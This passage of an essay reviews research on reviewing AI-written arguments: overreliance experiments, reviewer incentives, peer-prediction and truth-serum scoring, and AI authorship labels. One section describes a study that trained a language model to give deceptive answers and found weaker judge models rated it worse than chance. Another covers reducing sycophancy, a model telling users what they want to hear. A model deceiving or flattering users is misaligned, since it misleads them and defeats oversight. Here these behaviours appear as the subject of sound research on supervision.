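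The first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, measured the assistant's effect. People without it answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those who had it answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was faulty. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, meaning they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still accepted most of its answers, right or wrong. Having the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though it was wrong about half the time.

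In the second experiment, 485 people had the assistant for all but one of the puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the assistant. On the others it cut accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%, by a similar amount whether the assistant was right or wrong. When people under time pressure consulted the assistant, they followed 67.4% of its correct answers and 72.3% of its faulty ones, so they were not telling them apart. The group with unlimited time did little better (80.3% and 74.6%, a d′ of 0.2), and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit made people less selective.

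Time pressure made it harder to recover from bad advice. When people in a hurry consulted a faulty assistant, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time. They more often rejected its answer and gave another wrong one. A reader can sense that an argument is flawed but not have time to find the flaw.

The third experiment tested rewards with 450 participants. Some earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

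| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accepted a correct answer from the assistant | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected a faulty answer from the assistant | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| d′ (arithmetic from the two rows above) | 0.3 | 1.2 |

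(The last three rows cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant.)

For the group with neither bonus nor feedback, d′ is z(0.876) − z(0.800), or 1.16 − 0.84 = 0.32. For the other group, it is z(0.922) − z(0.577), or 1.42 − 0.19 = 1.23. The difference is nearly six times its standard error if every decision is treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. General distrust is also an unlikely explanation, because more suspicious readers would have rejected more of the assistant's correct answers, and this group accepted slightly more of them. This is one of the largest gains in discrimination that any aid has produced in an experiment with human readers and AI advice.

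Even with the bonus and feedback, people followed more than half of the assistant's wrong answers when they consulted it. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the assistant but only 45.5% when it was available and wrong. Averaged over trials where the assistant was right and trials where it was wrong, they solved 63.3%, no better than without it.

The first row of the table suggests that people became more discerning by getting better at solving the puzzles themselves. The bonus and feedback raised their accuracy without the assistant by more than 20 points. Somebody who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject "10 cents" without any skill in judging AI explanations. When people with the bonus and feedback consulted a faulty assistant, they rejected its answer for the right one 37% of the time and for another wrong one only about 5% of the time, which fits this explanation.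 In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were also less likely to follow faulty answers, which suggests that ability matters as well as effort.

Readers of a long philosophical argument can seldom check it by solving the problem themselves, because those who could would have little need for the argument.

### The money or the feedback?

Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Feedback could have helped on its own in at least two ways. Being told "incorrect" after an easy-looking puzzle warns people that the next one may be harder than it looks. If they had copied the assistant's answer, it also shows them that the assistant makes mistakes.

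Comparing the experiments suggests that feedback mattered a great deal. In Nairobi, raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 improved performance on similar puzzles by about 10 points. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, 20 cents, a lottery ticket and feedback improved performance by more than 20 points. This is only weak evidence, because the participants and puzzles differed and Carpenter and Munro found that small payments help even without feedback.

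Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the money at stake while people could get advice from a language model. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In two of the experiments, with 812 and 843 people, some participants had money at stake and others didn't, and some could ask for AI advice and others couldn't. The second of these gave the following results:

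| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, money at stake | AI, no stakes | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With AI available, people almost stopped admitting they didn't know, and were right much less often. Paying them for accuracy led them to ask for advice on fewer questions (4.5 of the six instead of 5.3) and raised their accuracy by five points, but they were still much less accurate than people without AI.

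The advice was wrong almost every time, so distrusting all of it would have raised accuracy just as well. The improvement is therefore not evidence that payment makes people more discerning.

The payment rule in the earlier of the two experiments also reveals something that money can't fix. Participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

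0.10p − 0.10(1 − p)

dollars, which is positive only when p is above one half. People with AI and money at stake answered about 17% of the questions correctly and declined only 2%, so they lost roughly six cents per question. They could have lost nothing by always saying "I don't know". Yet their average confidence was 73.5 on what appears to be a 100-point scale. If they believed they had nearly a three-in-four chance of being right, answering was a sensible way to try to earn money. A bonus gives people a reason to act on their beliefs about what they know, and the AI advice had made those beliefs wrong.

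A bonus does not always reduce overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers paid human raters extra for correct ratings, with and without AI assistance. The bonus did not raise overall accuracy in either case or make raters less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Raters offered the bonus may have done better on harder items, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.049). *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of money on people making decisions with AI advice as largely unexplored, and the few results since then are too inconsistent to settle the question. Based on these results, I think a bonus alone has a small and unreliable effect, and quick feedback probably accounts for much of Shaw and Nave's result.

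### When nobody can mark the answers

Shaw and Nave could tell people within seconds whether they were right, because every puzzle had a known answer. A reviewer who accepts an argument that a perfect computer copy of someone's mind would be the same person will never get such feedback. Events may eventually refute an argument that an AI system is safe, but too late for the feedback to be useful. Reviewers of contested arguments therefore can't be given immediate feedback, which was the most promising part of the experiment, or an ordinary accuracy bonus, since nobody knows which of them have earned it.

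Organisations could still give reviewers feedback on practice items. They might mix arguments with known flaws into a reviewer's workload and tell her afterwards which flaws she missed. For conceptual questions, they could use critiques that expert raters have already scored, such as those Cooper and colleagues collected, and show her where she disagreed with the experts. Shaw and Nave's participants became better at one narrow type of puzzle within a few minutes, but it is unclear how far such practice would carry over to real philosophical arguments. Reviewers trained to agree with a handful of raters would also learn those raters' blind spots. The practice set would have to include sound arguments too, because a reviewer who is corrected only for missing flaws will learn to reject everything.

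Holding reviewers accountable might help where there is no answer key for rewarding accuracy. A reviewer who has to defend her verdict to colleagues has a reason to look for weak points beforehand. Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the conditions that might change how readily people follow AI answers, but they did not test it. The closest evidence is an older finding that *When Thinking Pays Off* cites. Online workers who were paid and also had to consider how their peers would respond gave more accurate judgements than workers who were only paid. However, these workers did not have to answer to their peers, and they were not judging AI-written arguments.

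A reviewer who knows that her manager wants the report approved can satisfy him by approving it, so being accountable to him makes her less independent. She has more reason to examine the argument itself if she doesn't know what he thinks.

She will also respond to the mistakes people blame her for. Suppose that accepting a flawed argument costs her A in reputation, that rejecting a sound one costs her R, and that she thinks the argument has a probability s of being sound. Accepting it costs her less on average only if

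s > A / (A + R)

If a reader gets equal blame for accepting a flawed argument and for rejecting a sound one, she should accept any argument she thinks is more likely sound than not. If she gets nine times as much blame for accepting a flawed argument, she should accept only those she thinks are at least 90% likely to be sound. Shifting the blame changes only how confident she must be to accept an argument.

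Lopsided blame like this is likely in practice. When a safety argument that a reviewer approved turns out to be wrong, anyone can look up who approved it. When she rejects a sound one, its authors may complain, but later events rarely prove them right. A reviewer can therefore gain a reputation for rigour just by being severe. A public record of reviewers' verdicts would help only on questions that are eventually settled, and only if it counted wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals.

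### Paying for errors

A bounty pays readers for finding a specific flaw, so nobody has to decide whether the whole argument is sound. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth sent small cheques to readers who found mistakes in his books. An advantage of using bounties for AI-written arguments is that readers must say where the flaw is, so someone who correctly judges an argument to be flawed, but for the wrong reason, earns nothing.

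A fixed bounty for finding flaws attracts fewer readers as flaws become rarer or better hidden. If a careful reading takes a day that a reader values at $400, and she thinks she has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the bounty has to exceed $400 / 0.2 = $2,000 to be worth her time. If AI systems improve until that chance is 2%, it has to exceed $20,000. An unclaimed bounty could mean either that many people looked and found nothing or that nobody looked.

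Free reporting creates the opposite problem. If a rejected claim costs nothing, hunters should submit every doubt they have, and a language model can write them fifty plausible objections in a minute. The organisation can charge a fee F for each claim that it rejects. With a bounty of B, a hunter who thinks her claim has a chance r of being accepted should then submit it only if

r > F / (B + F)

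so a $2,000 bounty with a $500 fee discourages claims that have less than a 20% chance of success. The fee thins out the weakest objections, but it can also keep an unusual and correct one from being submitted if the hunter doubts that she can make the judge understand it.

Someone still has to decide which reported flaws deserve payment. That is easy if the person reporting a flaw can demonstrate it. If she only doubts a premise, the judge has to rely on his own opinion, and people will learn to submit the kinds of objection he tends to accept.

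## Can reviewers be rewarded when nobody knows the right answer?

An organisation without an answer key can still compare its reviewers with one another. The obvious method is to pay each reviewer for agreeing with the majority or with a randomly chosen colleague, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls "output agreement". But a reviewer who finds a flaw in a polished AI-written argument, and suspects that most of her colleagues will miss it, will probably lose the payment if she reports it. She does better by calling the argument sound.

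Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, to avoid this problem. These rules also score a reviewer against her colleagues, but they are meant to let her profit from reporting an unpopular opinion. Their purpose is to reveal what reviewers really think, which may still be wrong.

### Scoring a verdict as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, start with ratings on sites such as eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she won't report her bad experience. Miller and colleagues propose that a central office use her report to forecast another buyer's report and pay her according to how accurate the forecast was.

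Their worked example about products also applies to arguments. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and a careful reader finds sound ones convincing 85% of the time and flawed ones 45% of the time. She then finds 65% of arguments convincing overall. When an argument fails to convince her, the chance that it is sound drops from 50% to 21%, but the next reader still has a 54% chance of finding it convincing. If it does convince her, that chance is 71%.

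The office scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the reader honestly says that she was unconvinced, the office forecasts a 54% chance that the next reader will be convinced, and her expected score is

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

If she pretends to be convinced, the office forecasts 71%. She still believes the chance is 54%, so she expects

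0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

She earns more by being honest, even though she expects the next reader to disagree with her. The office can add a constant so that nobody owes money, and it can multiply the scores to make careful reading worth the effort. At $100 a point, she would earn about $6 more by being honest than by pretending.

This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that different impressions of an argument lead to different forecasts, a condition Miller and colleagues call "stochastic relevance". In the basic version, the office must also know how common sound arguments are and how readers respond to sound and flawed ones, and nobody has these numbers for philosophical arguments.

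### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way to do without them. Under his "Bayesian truth serum", each reader gives a verdict and also predicts what share of readers will give each possible verdict. A verdict earns more if it turns out to be more common than readers predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the formula. In slightly simplified notation, a reader who gives verdict k scores

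ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(qⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of readers who gave verdict k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of all readers' predictions of that share (for n readers, the nth root of the product of their predictions). The first term is the information score. The second is the prediction score, which is zero if the reader predicted the split perfectly and negative otherwise. In this term, qⱼ is her own prediction for verdict j, and Σⱼ sums over all possible verdicts. The positive number α sets how much the prediction score counts.

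Suppose 60% of readers call an argument sound, although everyone predicted 75%. "Unsound" then has 40% of the verdicts against a prediction of 25%, so its information score is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The score for "sound" is ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everybody's prediction was off by the same amount, which costs each reader

0.60 ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.40 ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.05

With α = 1, readers who said "unsound" score 0.42 and readers who said "sound" score −0.28. The scores always add up to zero when α = 1, so the dissenters' total gains equal the majority's total losses.

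A reader should not expect to gain by switching to the verdict she thinks will be rarer, because her own impression is evidence about what others think. In the example adapted from Miller and colleagues, a reader who finds an argument unconvincing expects 46% of readers to agree with her. She also knows that those who found it convincing will expect only 29% to be unconvinced, so the average prediction should be about 37%. She therefore expects people to underestimate how common "unsound" is. In a very large group, her expected information score is 0.15 if she says "unsound" and −0.19 if she says "sound". By the same reasoning, a reader who found the argument convincing expects 0.04 for "sound" and −0.34 for "unsound".

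### Letting a minority overrule the majority

Predictions can also help an organisation decide which verdict to believe. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is the state's big, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everybody to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and guessed that most people didn't. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing this "surprisingly popular" answer instead of the most popular one.

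Their explanation compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the real world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People don't know which world they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual 60% is lower than their predictions, which points to "no" even though a majority said yes.

Confidence doesn't always indicate which answer is right. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but opposite right answers. Weighting votes by confidence would give the same answer to both questions, so it would get one of them wrong.

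They tested the rule on 490 items, including American state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Where people had also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though this last difference could be due to chance. Compared with majority voting, it made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, so the rule had little scope to overturn a majority.

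Judging art prices resembles reviewing arguments when most of them are sound. People know expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call any particular work expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

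Reviewers who think flaws are rare may be just as slow to call an argument flawed. If an organisation knew that its reviewers were too lenient, it could require fewer votes to reject an argument. The surprisingly popular rule is useful because it can find a suitable threshold for each question without an answer key.

The method works best with a large group. In a panel of five, each vote changes the result by 20 percentage points, so one reader can easily decide which verdict looks surprisingly popular. The method also requires that somebody has seen the flaw. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

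### What reviewers can agree on without reading

Honesty is not the only equilibrium under these payment rules. If everybody else always says "sound", reading the argument won't help a reviewer predict their verdicts. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, she then maximizes her expected payment by saying "sound" too.

Some rules deal with this by comparing verdicts on several arguments. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced the idea in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), their rule assumes that any two raters' impressions are positively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended it to questions with more answers. In its simplest form, a reviewer earns one point for agreeing with a colleague on an argument they both reviewed, minus

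Σₛ F₁(s) F₂(s)

where F₁(s) and F₂(s) are how often the two reviewers give verdict s on other arguments, which only one of them has reviewed. The sum is the rate at which they would agree by chance, so two reviewers who always say "sound" earn nothing.

Shnayder and colleagues proved that, under their rule, honest reporting pays at least as much as any other equilibrium and more than reporting without looking at the items. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the basic rule requires the organiser to know which impressions tend to go together. In another version, the organiser estimates this from reports on many items.

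Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a serious weakness in such guarantees. The proofs assume that each reviewer gets only one impression of each item. But a student grading an essay can also see its length, formatting and any grammatical mistakes at a glance. If all the graders base their marks on one of these cues, they will agree far more often than if they had read the essays.

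The table applies the multi-task payment to the same readers as before. In the last row, both reviewers call an argument sound if it looks polished, and half of the arguments look polished.

| What both reviewers do | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Read carefully and report honestly | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |
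| Judge by polish | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Reviewers earn six times as much by judging polish as by reading honestly, and judging polish takes a few seconds. Even if 90% of the arguments looked polished, they would still earn 0.18 this way, more than twice as much as by reading honestly. Each reviewer only has to expect the others to skim, so they don't have to conspire.

Gao and colleagues proved that when careful reading takes effort and skimming doesn't, any rule that rewards reviewers based only on their reports has situations in which every reviewer would be better off if they all skimmed. The exception is when the organiser already knows how reviewers' careful impressions are related. This doesn't prove that real reviewers will skim. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported honestly under peer prediction, and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers.

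Fluent style is an obvious cue for reviewers of AI-written arguments. If nearly all of the arguments are equally fluent, reviewers can't use fluency to tell them apart, but they could still go by length, headings or how respectable the conclusion sounds. They could also all ask the same popular chatbot to judge the arguments. Their reports would then agree very closely, and a peer-prediction rule would reward them for it, even though the panel would miss any flaw the chatbot missed.

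Gao and colleagues recommend checking some of the reports against the verdicts of trusted evaluators. A reviewer gets a fixed payment for reports that nobody checks, and for the others a payment that depends on how well they match the trusted verdict. If a careful reading costs her C in time and effort, and reading carefully earns her an average of D more than skimming when somebody checks, she should read carefully as long as the chance of a check is at least

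C / D

For example, if a careful reading costs a reviewer $100 and earns her $500 more when somebody checks, the organisation has to check one report in five. Adding peer prediction for the unchecked reports never reduced the number of checks needed under any of the suitable rules that Gao and colleagues knew of, and it could increase the number. If everybody else is skimming, peer prediction pays a reviewer to skim too, so her expected reward from the checks has to exceed that payment plus the cost of reading.

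The trusted evaluators can make mistakes, but they must not share the reviewers' weakness for polished prose. An expert who did would reward skimming. Using arguments with planted flaws would avoid this problem, at least for the kinds of flaw people know how to plant.

### Written reviews and language models

A verdict of "sound" or "unsound" leaves out most of what a reviewer notices. Lu, Xu and colleagues extended peer prediction to written reviews in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024). A language model reads one review and predicts what another reviewer will write about the same item, and the first reviewer's payment depends on how accurate the prediction is. On reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the method's average scores distinguished reviews by people from reviews by GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5.

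That is encouraging because it shows such scores can pick up differences in quality between texts. It doesn't show that they reward the reviewer who finds a flaw. If she is the only one to notice a bad step in an argument, mentioning it barely helps the model predict a review by someone who missed it. She would earn more by raising objections others are likely to raise.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI systems' answers. An answer scores well if it helps a separate "expert" model predict another system's answer. If s is the answer being scored and t is the other answer, the score is

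ln P(t | s) − ln P(t)

or how much more likely the expert finds t after reading s. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess how others will get it wrong, while someone who is confused can't guess what a better-informed person will say.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) to give deceptive answers. Retraining it with peer-prediction scores restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. This worked better than having a judge model with either 0.135 billion or 7 billion parameters rate the answers directly. When judge models rated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, their ratings were a worse guide to honesty than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

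This suggests that a weak supervisor can learn something by comparing stronger systems' answers, even if it can't judge any single answer. The questions covered 85 subjects, including philosophy, but all had answers the researchers could check automatically. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion. Copies of one model that share a mistake could cause a similar problem without colluding, because each copy's wrong answer helps predict the others'.

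Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They had a model answer the same question many times and predict each time how all the answers would split. They used the truth serum score as a reward in training, without telling the model which answers were right. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

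Mytsyk and colleagues compared four peer-prediction rules, and only the two that gave larger rewards for rarer answers reduced sycophancy. They suggest that the larger rewards explain the improvement, but call this a conjecture because they tested only these rules on one dataset. The training presumably raised accuracy because the model had often known the right answer but given it up to please the user. This explanation doesn't cover mistakes the model sincerely believes, because in their theory the truthful answer is the one the model believes.

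### An argument about copied minds

Prelec and colleagues say that the surprisingly popular rule can handle claims that nobody can verify, such as conjectures about history or law, but they tested it only on questions with known answers. No experiment described here applies any of these methods to AI-written philosophy. The methods' assumptions give some idea of where they might work.

Asking reviewers to predict each other's answers looks most promising when some of them have seen a definite flaw. Suppose 30 out of 100 reviewers notice the problem with premise 2 of the Aunt Dahlia argument and correctly predict that 30% will call the argument unsound. The other 70 predict only 10%. The average prediction is 16%, which is below the actual 30%, so "unsound" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. A discussion would probably have reached the same answer, since the flaw is easy to demonstrate,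 but the predictions could help when reviewers can't meet.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 readers reject an argument because it assumes that a perfect computer copy of someone's mind would be the same person. If the dispute is familiar, readers on both sides may predict that about 30% will reject the argument. Neither verdict is then more popular than predicted, so the rule favours neither. If readers predicted fewer rejections, "unsound" would win, but only because they had underestimated how common a philosophical opinion is.

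In the Philadelphia example, the share of people who say yes depends on whether Philadelphia is the capital. For the same reasoning to work here, more readers would have to reject the premise about copied minds if it were false than if it were true. That is plausible if careful thought tends to lead people towards the truth about personal identity. But if readers' intuitions depend mainly on their temperament, education or favourite films, the same share could reject the premise either way. Even honest verdicts would then be no evidence of whether it is true.

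The payment rules also assume a common prior, meaning that readers start with the same beliefs and differ only in the private impressions they form afterwards. But philosophers from rival schools disagree before they open the report. Some readers may also know more than others about what their colleagues think. In the earlier example, where 60% of readers called the argument sound and the prediction was 75%, a reader who knew the real split in advance could have earned 0.47 by answering "unsound", even if she thought the argument was sound.

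Qiu and colleagues show that, under their scheme, a large and varied pool of reviewers can partly make up for differences in starting beliefs, but few organisations have many people who can review technical philosophy. The guarantee for the original truth serum also holds only for very large groups. Later versions work with small groups, although Mytsyk and colleagues note that an early one allowed only two possible answers.

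For a small panel, reviewers' predictions of their colleagues' verdicts are probably more useful for deciding what to discuss than for calculating payments. Collecting them adds a few seconds to a review that may take hours. If a reviewer calls an argument unsound but expects nearly everyone else to accept it, she may have noticed something they missed, or she may just hold an unusual view. The organisation can ask her to explain the flaw before anyone counts the votes.

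## Does labelling an argument as AI-written make readers scrutinise it?

Telling readers that an AI system wrote an argument takes only a few words, and the European Union's AI Act already requires such labels on some content. Supporters hope that labels will make people read more critically.

Labelling an argument as AI-written could lower readers' trust in the author, make the argument less persuasive, or help readers spot its flaws, and it can do one of these without the others. A reader might distrust the AI but still accept its conclusion, or reject the conclusion without noticing the argument's flaws. Most experiments measure trust or persuasion, perhaps because measuring whether readers spot flaws would require researchers to work out which arguments are sound.

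### Trust and persuasion

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but thought just as well of its advice and were just as willing to use or share it. In another experiment, people found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the label called the human an expert.

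*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on political messages. In July 2024, the researchers had 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

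Nearly everybody believed the labels (94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human one). The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label and 0.1 points more than those who saw no label, and both differences could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the message's effect by at most about 1.7 points compared with no label. The AI label also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was. Older participants were the exception, as messages with the AI label persuaded them about three points less than messages with the human one.

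According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, the label described an expert AI model trained in US policy. That sounds more impressive than "written by AI" and may have made readers trust the messages more. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people catch mistakes.

Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* describes a study in which people changed their beliefs more if they thought the AI was a human expert. Believing that it was ChatGPT made no difference to how much they changed their beliefs.

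Longoni and colleagues (2022) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when a label said an AI had generated them, whether the headlines were true or false. This change in response bias does the most harm when false headlines are rare. Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and a label lowers these figures to 60% and 30%. If only one headline in ten is false, the label lowers the share of headlines they judge correctly from 69% to 61%, because they reject more true headlines.

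### Arguing with a machine

People may be more easily persuaded if they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that he and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some they were talking to a chatbot and others they were talking to another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

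Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change a machine's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. This fits Mercier's view that people resist unwelcome messages largely by thinking of counterarguments. If they don't bother to think of any, they are less likely to resist.

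Arguing back less is worrying if people find flaws by raising objections. But the question of when to exercise has no right answer, and people who argue back may only be defending their first opinion. Those who argued less might have missed more flaws, or they might have been less stubborn. To find out which, researchers could have the model give sound arguments to some people and flawed ones to others, then see whether believing it is an AI increases acceptance of the flawed arguments more than the sound ones. Tomaino's account gives no figures for the size of the effect.

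Tormala and Lu explain a similar result differently. They found that people are more receptive to messages against their own position when told that an AI wrote them, apparently because they see AI as better informed than a human opponent, less biased and less intent on persuading them (reported in Stanford University, 2025). The two explanations suggest different remedies. If reviewers stay quiet because arguing with a machine seems pointless, it might help to have them send their objections to a human colleague. If they think the machine is impartial, it might help more to show them examples of its biases.

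Neither effect seems universal. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which talking to an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI.

### The same label on good and bad arguments

Testing whether a label helps readers tell good arguments from bad ones requires putting it on both. Karabelnicoff and Madsen did this in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, using invented emails from a London marketing agency. In each exchange, one employee asked another for advice. The adviser was reliable or unreliable, and gave a strong or weak argument. For about half of the participants, the adviser's emails ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)", although people had written all of them. Before and after reading the exchange, participants estimated how likely the employee who asked for advice was to follow it. The analysis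 covered 232 office workers from Britain, the United States and Canada.

The label reduced the emails' effect on these estimates by about 7 points out of 100. Strong arguments moved the estimates about 19 points more than weak ones did, and reliable senders moved them about 21 points more than unreliable ones. The label did not significantly change either gap. It made people more sceptical of both strong and weak arguments, which is another case of response bias. But the experiment was too small to settle whether the label changes these gaps, since the published statistics are consistent with a change of up to 7 points in the 19-point gap.

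The weak arguments relied on personal opinion, while the strong ones offered data and statistics. The weak arguments were therefore not necessarily unsound, and a flawed AI argument full of impressive figures would probably have counted as strong.

The fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues is a better test, because half of its news comments contained a definite reasoning error. The readers described earlier were one of five groups, and they knew nothing about who wrote the comments. The other four groups saw the same comments with an authorship label. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so only the label "human with AI assistance" was true. The table gives the average ratings for logic, out of 5.

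| Label | Comments without a fallacy | Comments with a fallacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

A wider gap means readers were better at telling fallacious comments from the rest. If anything, the gap was slightly narrower with the AI label than with no label, although ratings of fallacious comments did not differ significantly between those two groups. The AI label also didn't significantly lower trust in the commenter, which was 2.93 out of 5 with the label and 2.83 without.

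The human label had a much larger effect. It raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point but barely changed the ratings of the others. If it had only made readers more generous, both sets of ratings should have risen. Readers who saw either label that put the human first also spent about three minutes less on the task, or roughly six seconds less per comment. Nahar and colleagues think these readers relied more on the label and less on the reasoning.

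An AI label probably helps most when readers would otherwise assume that a person did the thinking. This matters for AI-written research that appears under a researcher's name. Participants in this experiment took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas polished by a person. If an AI system produced most of the reasoning in a report, a note acknowledging AI assistance could leave readers nearly as uncritical as no mention of AI. Saying which parts of the argument came from the system would be more useful.

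The effect of the human label needs replication, particularly because a similar label made so little difference to persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The AI label may also have a benefit that this task did not show, because all the readers had first been introduced to fallacies and were already looking for mistakes. Somebody reading a report for its conclusions is less alert and might benefit more from a reminder that a machine wrote it. Researchers could test this by giving such readers longer arguments, some sound and some flawed, and asking afterwards which step, if any, had failed.

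Nahar and colleagues also had three language models rate the comments under the same labels, which made little difference to their ratings. A model could therefore be a useful second reader when a reviewer might be swayed by the author's name. But none of the models separated fallacious comments from the others as well as the people without a label did. (The models' instructions did not include the introduction to fallacies.)

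### Error rates and typical flaws

"Written by AI" tells readers nothing about how often the system is wrong or what kind of mistakes it makes. A label could give its error rate instead. Take the careful reader from the discussion of peer prediction, who finds 85% of sound arguments convincing and 45% of flawed ones. The chance that an argument she finds convincing is sound depends on how common flaws are:

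| Share of the system's arguments that are flawed | Chance that a convincing one is sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 32% |

If accepting a flawed argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one, she should accept the argument in the first two cases and reject it in the third, even though it looks the same to her each time. With a plain AI label, she has to guess the error rate. Knowing the rate helps her set her threshold for accepting arguments, but it doesn't make her better at seeing flaws.

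Somebody also has to measure the rate. That is feasible for computer programs or arithmetic, but for philosophical arguments an organisation would have to rely on expert ratings like those Cooper and colleagues collected. The measured rate could also be badly wrong for a new model or an unfamiliar subject.

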